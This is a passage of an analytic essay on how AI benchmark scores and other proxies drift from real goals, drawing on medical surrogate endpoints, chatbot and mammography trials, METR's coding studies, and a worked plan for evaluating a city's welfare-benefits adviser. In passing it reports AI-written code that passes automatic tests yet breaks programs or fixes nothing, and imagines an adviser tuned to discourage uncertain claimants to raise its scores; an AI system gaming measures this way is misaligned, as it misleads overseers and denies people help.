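But Neth's model explains only part of what Nguyen describes. It keeps a person's true values fixed while their behaviour moves away from those values, whereas in value capture the values themselves change. Someone who now cares only about steps has lost nothing when judged by their new values. They are worse off only when judged by their old ones, and the argument about autonomy gives a reason to use the old ones, because the person worked them out from experience and took the new ones from a device.

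Neth's most practical remedy is to pursue the best available proxy, stop when things seem to be getting worse, and then look for a better one. This doesn't require anyone to measure the true value, but somebody must have a general sense of whether things are improving. Neth admits that this is often hard to know, and it is harder still for people who have come to judge by the number, because they take a rising number as improvement. Value capture can therefore disable the main safeguard against proxy failure, which is a reason to treat it as a separate problem.

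### What AI researchers and employers count

Much AI research aims at higher benchmark scores, but researchers don't always say what the scores are for. Abeba Birhane and colleagues read 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences for *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022). About 15% of the papers explained how the work connected to a need in society, and 1% discussed possible harms. The papers date from 2008–09 and 2018–19, so the figures describe the field before today's chatbots.

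A paper that mentions no social need isn't proof of surrogation, since a faster way to train models may have hundreds of uses, and its inventors may know them well. But readers of the 85% of papers that mentioned no such need had to trust that the work would help anybody, and a student who learned the field from those papers would have seen little discussion of whether it would.

Some people resist surrogation, or treating the measure as the goal, when they judge AI. When a program passes a test of intelligence, such as playing chess well, sceptics often reply that the test wasn't what they meant by intelligence. Critics accuse them of moving the goalposts. Neth defends the sceptics' response as a sensible way to update an imperfect proxy, since a program that passes without general intelligence shows that the test was flawed. This defence would be weak, however, if the sceptics couldn't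 explain what the old test had missed, because then no result could ever count as evidence of intelligence.

In 2026 some workplaces had leaderboards for a cruder measure, the number of *tokens* people used. Tokens are the words or parts of words that language models process, and counting them gives a rough guide to how much computing someone has used. People called the race to climb the leaderboards "tokenmaxxing". In *AI success depends on business outcomes, not usage vanity metrics*, an opinion piece for TechRadar, Finlayson (2026) rejects such rankings.

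The objection is sound, because token counts measure how much employees use AI, not what they produce with it. Suppose one employee uses 500 tokens to get a correct spreadsheet formula, while another leaves an AI agent running overnight, uses 5 million tokens and gets nothing usable. The second employee scores 10,000 times as high. Token use may once have been a fair sign of who was learning to use the new tools, but ranking employees by it gives everyone a reason to waste tokens. Employees who waste tokens to raise their rank are gaming the measure. A manager who sees the total rise and concludes that the company is becoming more productive is mistaking the measure for the goal, which is called surrogation.

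### Solved problems and mathematical understanding

In September 2026, mathematicians began arguing publicly about whether a measure of progress in their field still reflected its goal. On September 8, OpenAI published a solution, found by AI, to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous award in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). By September 16 it had more than 7,200 signatures.

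Terence Tao, one of the 25 prize winners, had long been optimistic about AI and had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier. *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026) quotes his later complaint that companies were racing to build powerful autonomous AI "regardless of their actual value to society". In the same week, other mathematicians launched an Association for Human Mathematics.

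The signatories accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields and could improve the study of mathematics, but they object to companies using famous problems as a benchmark. They write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal of "conceptual understanding and insight".

While people did the solving, the number of solved problems was a good proxy for new understanding, which nobody measured directly. There was hardly any way to solve a famous problem without understanding something new, and whoever had the idea could then explain it to others. According to the signatories, other mathematicians usually then discussed the solution, gave talks about it and simplified it, until ideally it reached a textbook that a student could follow.

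An AI system can produce a correct proof without any person having had the idea behind it. The proof may well contain new ideas, but people learn them only if mathematicians find and explain them. The signatories complain that companies often rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to write them up properly, isolate the new methods or credit earlier work. If proofs arrive faster than people can study them, the number of solved problems will rise much faster than understanding, even if nobody cheats and every proof is correct.

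AI companies have little reason to stop using solved problems as a measure, because they want to show that a model is capable, and a solved problem is still good evidence of that. It is now weaker evidence that people understand more mathematics, but the companies are not using it to measure that, so they are not mistaking the measure for the goal. People who read the headlines or fund the research are most at risk of doing so, if they take each solution as the same kind of progress as before.

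### What people learn from problems they don't solve

Unsolved problems also had a value that nobody counted. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, gives an example from his own childhood. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no two positive cubes add up to another cube, and that the same is true of every higher power. He began by looking at the gaps between successive cubes, and then at the gaps between those gaps:

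| Step | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Cubes | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 |
| Gaps | 7, 19, 37, 61 |
| Gaps between the gaps | 12, 18, 24 |
| One step further | 6, 6 |

He found that the process always ends in a constant, such as 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 for cubes and 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 for fourth powers. This got him no closer to a proof, and the hours he spent on it would have added nothing to a count of solved problems. But they helped him understand the subject much better when teachers later covered it.

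In *The Mathematicians are struggling*, Gans (2026) makes a similar comparison with university libraries in the 1980s. People who went to the shelves for one book often found a more interesting one beside it, which stopped happening once they could look things up online. An AI system that goes straight to the answer may likewise keep mathematicians from making discoveries along the way.

The story about Fermat also counts against the gloomiest version of this worry. Gowers started with the case of cubes, which Euler had solved more than 200 years earlier, but he still learned from it because he didn't know that. Students can keep learning from problems that a machine has solved, as long as they don't look up the answer. It may be harder to replace the reason experienced mathematicians have to spend years on a problem that an AI system might settle next week.

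### The replies to the declaration

Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) includes a reply by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind (not the philosopher Nguyen who wrote about value capture). He agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. Geometric constructions gave way to symbolic calculation, and later to proofs that rely on computers. The classification of finite simple groups, a result about symmetry, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Mathematicians also routinely use theorems they don't fully understand, so he considers verified machine proofs an addition to their tools.

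The classification shows that a human solution doesn't guarantee human understanding. But it doesn't show that people will understand machine solutions as well as they understand human ones. The mathematicians who wrote that proof understood their own parts of it, while there may be nobody who understands even part of a machine's proof.

Nguyen also compares famous problems with finding longitude at sea, which took enormous skill until satellite navigation made it easy, and nobody mourns the skill. This comparison assumes the point in dispute. Sailors wanted to know their position, and satellite navigation gives them that. Machine proofs would serve mathematicians just as well if they mainly wanted to know which statements are true. Knowing that may be all that matters to an engineer who needs a result, and Nguyen is right that such truths have a value of their own, but the signatories were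 writing about a different goal.

Gowers, himself a Fields Medalist, agrees with much of the declaration, including that mathematics faces a crisis. He didn't sign mainly because he doesn't fully accept its account of the goal. He argues that mathematicians range from those who mainly want to solve problems, and value understanding as a means to that, to those who mainly want to understand, and value problems as a means. He thinks having both has been good for the subject, and he didn't want to tell many mathematicians, himself included, that their temperament is wrong. He discloses that OpenAI has given him free and early access to models but has never paid him.

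This objection matters for the whole idea of surrogation, because one can't call a measure a mere proxy without settling what the goal is, and people in the same field may have different goals. A mathematician who knowingly prefers solving problems isn't making a mistake. But the spectrum is less reassuring about AI than it seems, because people at the problem-solving end presumably want to solve problems themselves, not just have them solved, and a machine's solution doesn't give them that either.

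In the second reply published by Proofs and Prompts, M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees about understanding but finds the declaration naive. He argues that nobody should have expected large companies to share mathematicians' aims. His more serious objection is that universities have long rewarded output themselves. Postdocs get jobs on the strength of their publication lists, and departments count papers and citations. Doğan argues that it would be strange to spend decades building institutions that reward output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. He thinks the medallists wasted a chance to push for different rewards.

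That is the most useful of the criticisms, because it concerns something mathematicians can change without the companies' agreement. Paper counts were always a poor measure of understanding, but they did less harm when each paper took a person months of thought. To check how closely paper counts still track understanding, universities could take problems that AI solved a year earlier and see how many of the proofs have an explanation that graduate students can follow, and how many have helped people prove something else. The accounting experiments suggest basing rewards on several measures and giving people a real part in deciding what the department is for. Those experiments involved managers and bonuses, so they are weak evidence about mathematicians, but neither change would be hard to try.

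## Whether better scores bring better outcomes for people

Experiments can sometimes settle whether people still get what they want as a measure rises. Medicine has the most experience with this, because researchers have long judged treatments by measurements they can take sooner than the outcome patients care about.

### The drugs that steadied the heartbeat

A trial that counts deaths may need thousands of patients and many years, so researchers often measure something earlier or easier, such as blood pressure instead of strokes. Such a substitute is called a *surrogate endpoint*, the medical version of a proxy.

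After a heart attack, some people have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. These patients are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. The researchers randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo only after checking that a drug suppressed their extra beats, so by that measure the drugs worked in everyone who went on to take them.

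NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final figures for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Abnormal heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. The researchers had stopped this part of the trial early, in 1989, and could not explain the extra deaths. A third drug, moricizine, also did harm at first. During the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of the 665 patients taking it died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of the 660 who did not take it.

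### Prentice's criterion

Also in 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a definition of a good surrogate, which *Informed decision‐making* sets out. A valid test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Let S be the surrogate, Z the treatment a patient receives, and λ(t) the risk at time t of the true outcome, such as death, for a patient who has not yet had it. The main condition is

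λ(t | S, Z) = λ(t | S).

Once you know a patient's surrogate measurement, knowing which treatment the patient had must give you no further information about the risk. The surrogate must also give some information about the risk, so λ(t | S) ≠ λ(t), and a treatment that changes the surrogate must change the average risk.

In an invented case like CAST, 10% of untreated patients with extra beats die within a year, compared with 4% of untreated patients without them. A drug stops the extra beats in everyone who takes it but adds 8 percentage points to their risk of dying in some other way. Among patients with no extra beats, 12% of those on the drug die, compared with 4% of those not taking it. The main condition fails even though extra beats predict death well in untreated patients, so researchers could not have found the problem from data on untreated patients alone, however much they collected.

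The condition is extremely strict because the surrogate has to account for all of the treatment's effects on the outcome, including those from side effects. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this standard probably unrealistic. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* describes Prentice's criteria as important in theory but "of limited usefulness in practice".

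Researchers often use a looser version with four conditions: the treatment must improve the true outcome, it must improve the surrogate, the two must be correlated, and the treatment's effect on the true outcome must stop being statistically significant after adjusting for the surrogate. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint* reports that in patients with multiple sclerosis who took the drug natalizumab, relapses in the first year met these conditions as a surrogate for lasting disability at two years. This is useful because doctors can count relapses a year earlier. But a surrogate can easily meet the last condition by accident, because a small trial may fail to detect the effect that remains. Meeting the conditions for natalizumab is also weak evidence about a drug with different side effects.

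For an AI system, S could be a benchmark score, Z could be the system that people use, and the true outcome could be what happens to those people. The score meets Prentice's main condition if people do equally well with any two systems that have the same score. It would fail if, for example, two medical chatbots got the same exam mark but patients did better with one because only that one asked about symptoms they had forgotten to mention.

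### Medical advice from chatbots

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how much chatbots help people without medical training. In autumn 2024, they asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine themselves in medical scenarios, such as one in which a 20-year-old student suddenly develops a terrible headache at the cinema. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

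The researchers randomly assigned participants to use OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, or Cohere's Command R+, or to join a comparison group. The comparison group could use whatever they normally would at home, and mostly relied on web search or their own knowledge.

When the researchers gave the models the full text of a scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the comparison group at choosing what to do, and the comparison group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

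The transcripts show that correct answers were lost at two points. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because people left things out. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the user's first message gave only some of the necessary information, and in 9 of those 16 the user never mentioned any further symptoms. Second, people were poor at picking out the correct suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 39% were correct, which is little better than picking from the models' suggestions at random.

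The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Ordinary tests would not have predicted these results. The researchers took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models mostly scored above the human pass mark of about 60%, and in several cases a score above 80% corresponded to a success rate below 20% among users. The researchers then replaced the human participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did. Their results for a scenario did not predict how often real people would name a relevant condition in it, and only weakly predicted how often they would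 choose the right action.

Bean, Payne and colleagues studied healthy people imagining they had symptoms, who may have tried less hard than people who were ill and frightened. The models they tested are also old. Newer models know more medicine, but it is unclear how much that helps, because a lack of knowledge was not the main problem in 2024. A model that asked better questions might help more.

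Some evidence from 2026 suggests that language models are still weak at asking questions. *MentalHospital* (2026) compared 12 models with psychiatric clinicians in simulated consultations. The best models scored higher than the clinicians for diagnostic rigour (3.14 against 2.54) and choice of treatment (3.48 against 2.96), but lower for professional interviewing (3.72 against 4.25). This fits the pattern from 2024, in which models did better on knowledge than on drawing information out of people. However, the study concerns clinicians' work, and it used simulated patients, which proved misleading in tests of how models serve the public.

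### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

A much larger trial had better results. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to breast screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read every mammogram in the group without AI. In the AI group, software sorted the mammograms by risk, so that one radiologist read the low-risk ones and two read the high-risk ones. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

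The main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening misses and that doctors diagnose within the next two years or before the next screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a reduction of 12%. The 95% confidence interval ranges from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that screening with AI was no more than 20% worse, and it did.

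Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, a statistically significant difference. False alarms were equally common in both groups. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that an earlier analysis found AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. It also states that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years, a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

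Interval cancers matter more than the detection rate, because the detection rate can rise even if interval cancers don't fall. The detection rate is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. It was 338 out of 420 (80.5%) with AI and 262 out of 355 (73.8%) without it. Screening with AI therefore found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. If interval cancers had not fallen at all, the detection rate would still have risen to 78.4%, a gain about two thirds as large as the actual one.

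Chance aside, most of the extra cancers would not have become apparent within two years. Finding them early may save lives if they would have become dangerous later. But some might never have caused harm, and for women with those cancers, earlier detection means only unnecessary treatment. A rising detection rate doesn't show how many of the extra cancers are of each kind.

The table shows how far each measure in these medical studies is from survival.

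| Measure | What still has to go right before people live longer |
|---|---|
| Chatbot's score on exam questions | People must describe their symptoms, recognise the right suggestion, act on it and get treatment that works |
| Condition that a chatbot's user names | The user must act on it and get treatment that works |
| Course of action that the user chooses | The user must follow it and get treatment that works |
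| Extra heartbeats | The drug that suppresses them must do no greater harm |
| Cancers found at screening | They must be dangerous, and treating them earlier must work better |
| Interval cancers | Having fewer of them must lead to fewer deaths |
| Deaths in CAST | Nothing |

The rate of interval cancers is fairly closely linked to survival, because these cancers are often more aggressive than those found at screening. In the Swedish trial, the group screened with AI also had fewer interval cancers of more serious kinds, including 38 large ones, compared with 48 in the group screened without it. Even so, nobody yet knows whether AI screening saves lives. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a radiologist who did not take part in the trial, notes in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) that it did not evaluate long-term outcomes, and he describes lower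 mortality only as a potential effect.

The trial is still strong evidence of a benefit. If screening is about as safe as before and takes much less work, radiologists have more time for other patients, whether or not the 12% is real. The result may not hold everywhere, since the trial covered one country, one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists.

AI support does not always help radiologists. Bean, Payne and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and worse than the AI did alone. The Swedish software may have helped more partly because it also set how many radiologists would read each image. That part of the benefit did not depend on whether a radiologist accepted the software's advice.

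### Code that passes its tests

Automatic tests are the usual proxy for good code. A project's *maintainers*, the programmers who decide which changes to accept, are best placed to judge the code itself. In 2025, METR made a small comparison of test results and human review, with 18 tasks, one model and its own staff as reviewers.

For a larger follow-up, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark that OpenAI abandoned in February 2026. The maintainers reviewed 296 code changes written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

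Maintainers don't always agree with each other, so METR also showed them changes by human programmers that the projects had accepted years before. They accepted only 68% of these. METR counted 68% as full marks, so a model with an acceptance rate of 34% would score 50%. Even after this correction, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests. Some of the rejected code was untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but some broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the problem at all.

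METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work, because each had a single attempt, whereas a human programmer would usually get comments and try again. The scores were also informative, since maintainers accepted more of the later models' work. The acceptance rate seems to have risen about 10 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but that estimate is uncertain and shrinks when METR includes only the best model of each period.

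OpenAI audited the same benchmark and found that tests can also be too strict, rejecting acceptable solutions. METR's maintainers saw this less often. They found an acceptable solution among the rejected ones for only 1 of 27 problems. The two results are compatible because OpenAI audited only problems that its model often failed, where faulty tests would be more common.

### Developers who felt faster

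In early 2025, when the best models could solve about half of SWE-bench Verified on their own, METR tested whether AI saved time for 16 experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. The developers listed 246 tasks, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Yet the developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster, as Dubach (2026) notes. Most companies rely on this kind of impression to judge whether AI saves time.

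METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Neither result was statistically significant, and METR considers both unreliable, mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

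A trial can miss the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. AI saves 8 hours on two of them and nothing on the rest, so it cuts the total from 100 hours to 84. If the developer keeps those two tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is zero. Because of this selection, METR thinks the real savings in its trial were probably larger than it estimated, but it can't say by how much. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged people from taking part, and developers who did something else while an AI agent ran found it hard to report their hours.

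Giving everyone the same task avoids much of this problem. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. METR randomly assigned them to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The better model helped people here, but this was a pilot with one task, and the task suits AI well because the program's running time shows at once whether a change worked.

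Time saved is a proxy for valuable work. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in spring 2026, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. One reason may be that people use AI for things that would once have taken too long to be worth doing. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an afternoon instead of a week, even though the project may not need one.

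Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people claimed on at least two questions that AI had made their work at least 10 times as valuable. METR was able to look at published work from two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating.

### From more code to more software

A company benefits from faster programmers only if the rest of its work keeps up. Dubach puts writing code at 25% to 35% of software development. At 30%, a 100-hour project includes 30 hours of writing code. Doubling the speed of that part shortens the project to 85 hours, and even if the code were written instantly, the project would still take 70 hours.

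Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026 to compare firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all. AI agents increased lines of code by 30% and changes submitted for review by 23%. But the number of tasks that firms finished and put into use did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. The extra code piled up at the review stage. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and more of the code needed revision.

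MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes a study by Mert Demirer and colleagues in which developers with AI tools increased their coding activity by up to 180%, but started only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. More apps reached the app stores, without a matching rise in downloads or user reviews.

A 30% increase in releases would be impressive on its own, but it is much smaller than the earlier figure of 180%. Downloads are also an imperfect measure of value, because people have limited time for new apps, and a program that a hundred engineers depend on will never have many downloads. Still, across all these figures, the gains shrink as the measures get closer to what a customer would notice.

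### Scientists' hours and untested ideas

Scientists report a similar bottleneck. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 researchers in the US and the UK for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech (*AI in Science*, 2026). On average, the researchers said AI saved them nearly 7 hours a week, most of which they put back into research. But nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses (noted in Gamble, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, 2026), and many wanted better ways to check what AI produces.

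Suppose a laboratory comes up with 10 hypotheses a month and can test 10. With AI, it comes up with 15 and can test 11. Its backlog grows by 4 a month, but it tests 10% more than before. A growing backlog is compatible with faster progress, though the gain is much smaller than the number of new ideas suggests. The backlog could even help if scientists now choose the best 11 of 15 ideas instead of testing whatever they have. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) uses the same survey to support the point that AI has helped less with laboratory work, where many hypotheses have to wait.

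The scientists estimated the 7 hours themselves, and the developers in METR's first trial were wrong about whether AI saved them any time. The scientists may be better judges, but the survey can't show that they are, and Google sells the kind of tool the survey covered.

Expectations are even less direct evidence of outcomes. For *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), OpenAI staff and colleagues studied academic users of ChatGPT. Of those who answered a survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. But over half of the average scientist's scientific messages were for reading and writing, and saving time on those tasks speeds up discovery only where they were delaying it.

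### Tests built on real work

If exam questions are too far from useful work, models can be tested on the work itself. Epoch AI, a research organisation, did this with its own tasks. According to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

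This result is a reason not to assume that a model with a top score is ready to do a job. But a model that falls short of an employee's standard can still save the employee hours, for example by writing a first draft. The result also comes from one organisation, whose work is unlike that of a hospital or a law firm.

The results of these tests still depend on who marks the work. METR suspects that the gap it found between automatic tests and maintainers' judgement also affects GDPval-AA, a benchmark of tasks from paid occupations. A client who pays for a report may reject it for reasons that no scoring rule covers, such as a tone that would offend the board.

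Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, tested 35 versions of mostly open models on routine office tasks with files, spreadsheets and databases. Rankings on traditional benchmarks predicted the results poorly, and newer models did not always beat their predecessors. Roig works for a company that is promoting this benchmark as a standard, and most of the models are now well out of date. The office tasks are also a benchmark with its own scoring rule, so the disagreement shows that a buyer can't rely on any one ranking, but not which ranking is closer to useful work.

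### When a score predicts a benefit

Scores predicted benefits best when the test included the people who would use the system. The Swedish trial measured radiologists and software together in a working screening programme, so its detection rate included the effect of radiologists ignoring the software's advice. MedQA tested the chatbots alone, but most failures in the Oxford study occurred in the conversations between chatbots and users. A score for a model alone is more informative when the model also works alone in practice, or when the person's part is too simple to get wrong.

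The benefit of a better score also depends on whether it measures the step that holds up the rest of the work. Faster coding helps a great deal at a firm where finished designs wait months for a programmer, but very little at one where finished code waits for a reviewer. Even at the first firm, the benefit can run out once AI has removed the bottleneck, because another step then limits the gains.

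A score predicts benefit only if the system has no important effects that the score leaves out, which is what Prentice's main condition requires. Such effects were unlikely in METR's pilot, because people wanted a faster program and the score was the program's speed. They are much more likely in medical advice, where a chatbot can also reassure someone who ought to be worried. Even experts can miss them. Heart specialists in the 1980s had good reasons to believe in the drugs later tested in CAST, and it took a trial that counted deaths to show that the drugs were killing people.

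A link between a score and an outcome may also fail to carry over to the next system. According to later work on surrogate endpoints, summarised in the CONSORT-Surrogate paper, a surrogate must predict the true outcome in future studies as well as in the one that validated it. This is hard in medicine and harder in AI, where developers replace their models every few months. The Oxford researchers tested their three chatbots in 2024 and published in 2026, when few people would still have chosen any of them. Such a study can stay useful after its models are replaced if it explains where the benefit was lost, because some problems, such as people leaving out symptoms, occur with any chatbot.

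## Evaluating an AI system against a social need

Before buying an AI system, a city or hospital can plan to follow people from the system's output to the benefit and see where they drop out. The plan has seven steps: name the need and who has it, write out the chain from output to benefit, measure several links of the chain, check early measures against the outcome, keep an audit measure, introduce the system at random or in stages, and decide in advance when to retire each measure. In an invented example, a city is considering an AI adviser that tells people which welfare benefits they can claim.

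### Whose need it is

Residents who are entitled to a benefit but don't receive it need the money. If there are 10,000 of them, the outcome to measure is how many get paid. The city could describe its need as a chatbot that answers questions about benefits correctly, but that would describe a product rather than what the residents lack.

Other people may see the need differently. The finance department may mainly want shorter queues at its offices, and a claimants' group may want simpler forms, which could make the adviser unnecessary. The economist Daron Acemoglu raises the same problem about AI in general in *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (2026). He asks which humans' objectives AI companies mean when they talk about systems that depart from human objectives.

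Manheim recommends structured discussion before anyone chooses a measure, to find something that everybody can accept. He warns that a measure built on incompatible goals is often worse than no measure. But these discussions are slow and expensive, so he thinks they suit large projects better than small ones. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Hidden Governance in AI* (2022), choices about training data, thresholds and screen design can amount to policy, yet many government agencies buy AI through a process that gives the public no chance to comment on those choices.

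When discussion doesn't produce agreement, someone has to decide, preferably someone voters can remove from office. A written statement of the need, with the objections to it, lets politicians decide before they spend the money and makes it harder for anyone to redefine success afterwards.

### From an answer to a payment

Of the 10,000 eligible people, 40% use the adviser. It gives 92% of them a correct answer, 50% of those people apply, and the city approves 90% of the applications. The number of people helped is

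10,000 × 0.40 × 0.92 × 0.50 × 0.90 = 1,656.

| Step | Rate | People remaining | Extra people helped if the rate were 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the adviser | 40% | 4,000 | 2,484 |
| Gets a correct answer | 92% | 3,680 | 144 |
| Applies | 50% | 1,840 | 1,656 |
| Gets approval | 90% | 1,656 | 184 |

Raising accuracy from 92% to 98% would help 108 more people, while raising the share who apply from 50% to 60% would help 331 more. The rates multiply, so the gain depends on the proportional increase in each, which is 6.5% for accuracy and 20% for applications.

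An accuracy benchmark covers only the second step. A supplier that reached 98% could truthfully say it had removed three quarters of the errors, which sounds like a much bigger improvement than 108 people in 10,000. The benchmark would miss the 6,000 people who never open the adviser and the 1,840 who get the right answer but don't apply. Some of them may lack a document or fear that applying will lead to an investigation. A mostly pre-filled form might help them more than a better model. The 92% may also be too high if the test questions state all the relevant facts, since real users leave things out, as they did with the medical chatbots.

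The links can also affect each other. Suppose the supplier reaches 98% accuracy by adding warnings and exceptions to every answer, and the share of people who apply drops from 50% to 45%. The adviser now helps 1,588 people, 68 fewer than before. If the share fell below about 47%, the gain from better accuracy would be lost.

*Applied and Filtered* (2026) uses five years of decision data to audit a public employment agency's AI system for differences between groups at several points in the recruitment process. Researchers have written a great deal about this kind of public-sector AI but have seldom independently evaluated a system already in use.

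### Keeping the measures apart

A city that measures every link will be tempted to combine the results, because it is easier to write a contract around one number. Suppose it averages the four rates, which gives 68%. The supplier then fixes the remaining errors and makes the adviser discourage anyone whose case looks uncertain. Accuracy rises to 100% and the approval rate to 98%, but only 40% of people apply. The average rises to 69.5%, while the number of people helped falls from 1,656 to 1,568.

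In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) object to merged scores because they hide trade-offs of this kind and encourage overconfidence. Manheim, however, thinks a combined measure can help when people disagree about the goal or don't know what causes it, because conflicting measures are harder to game together. That argument is weak for the adviser, because the city knows which outcome it wants. The city would do better to judge the adviser by the number of people paid, and use the four rates to find out where the others drop out.

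Even the number of people paid can mislead if the city looks only at the total. Say one adviser gets benefits to 30% of fluent speakers of the local language and 10% of everyone else, while another manages 32% and 12%. The second is better for both groups. But if the first works in a district where 80% of people are fluent and the second in one where 20% are, the first has the higher overall rate, 26% compared with 16%. Manheim cites a real case of this reversal in school rankings, where diverse areas looked worse overall even though they served every group of pupils better.

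### When the outcome arrives late

The city will know within weeks whether somebody has applied, but it may take years to know whether the benefit kept people out of debt, and some decisions can't wait that long. Manheim describes a RAND report on automated vehicles that distinguishes leading measures, which are available early, from lagging ones, which may come too late but have a closer causal link with the goal. An early measure is useful only if it predicts the later one, which is also true of surrogate endpoints in medicine.

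The city could therefore use applications within 30 days as its early measure, and follow the first 2,000 users for a year to see whether they were paid and what happened to their debts. It should compare these results across different versions of the adviser. If the version that produces more applications doesn't produce more payments, the early measure is no longer a good reason to choose it. The supplier may have replaced the adviser by the time the debt figures arrive, so the city should avoid long contracts until then.

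Once anyone gains by raising an early measure, it also needs a second measure to audit it. In the 2000s, English hospitals had targets for waiting times in emergency departments. Thomas and Uminsky cite a study in which official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen in less than four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they were. Some hospitals had kept patients waiting in ambulances, and others had put stretchers in hallways and called them "beds". Patients can misremember how long they waited, but a gap of 21 percentage points was large enough to investigate. To audit the adviser, someone outside the department could phone 200 randomly chosen eligible people every three months and ask whether the money had reached them.

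An audit measure has to be independent of the measure it checks. Gasser and colleagues give the example of the Hubble Space Telescope, which produced blurred images after its launch in 1990 because its mirror was misshapen by just over two microns. Ground tests had confirmed the mirror's shape, but the instruments were miscalibrated and there was no effective independent check. Measuring more carefully with the same instruments would not have revealed the error.

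### Introducing the adviser

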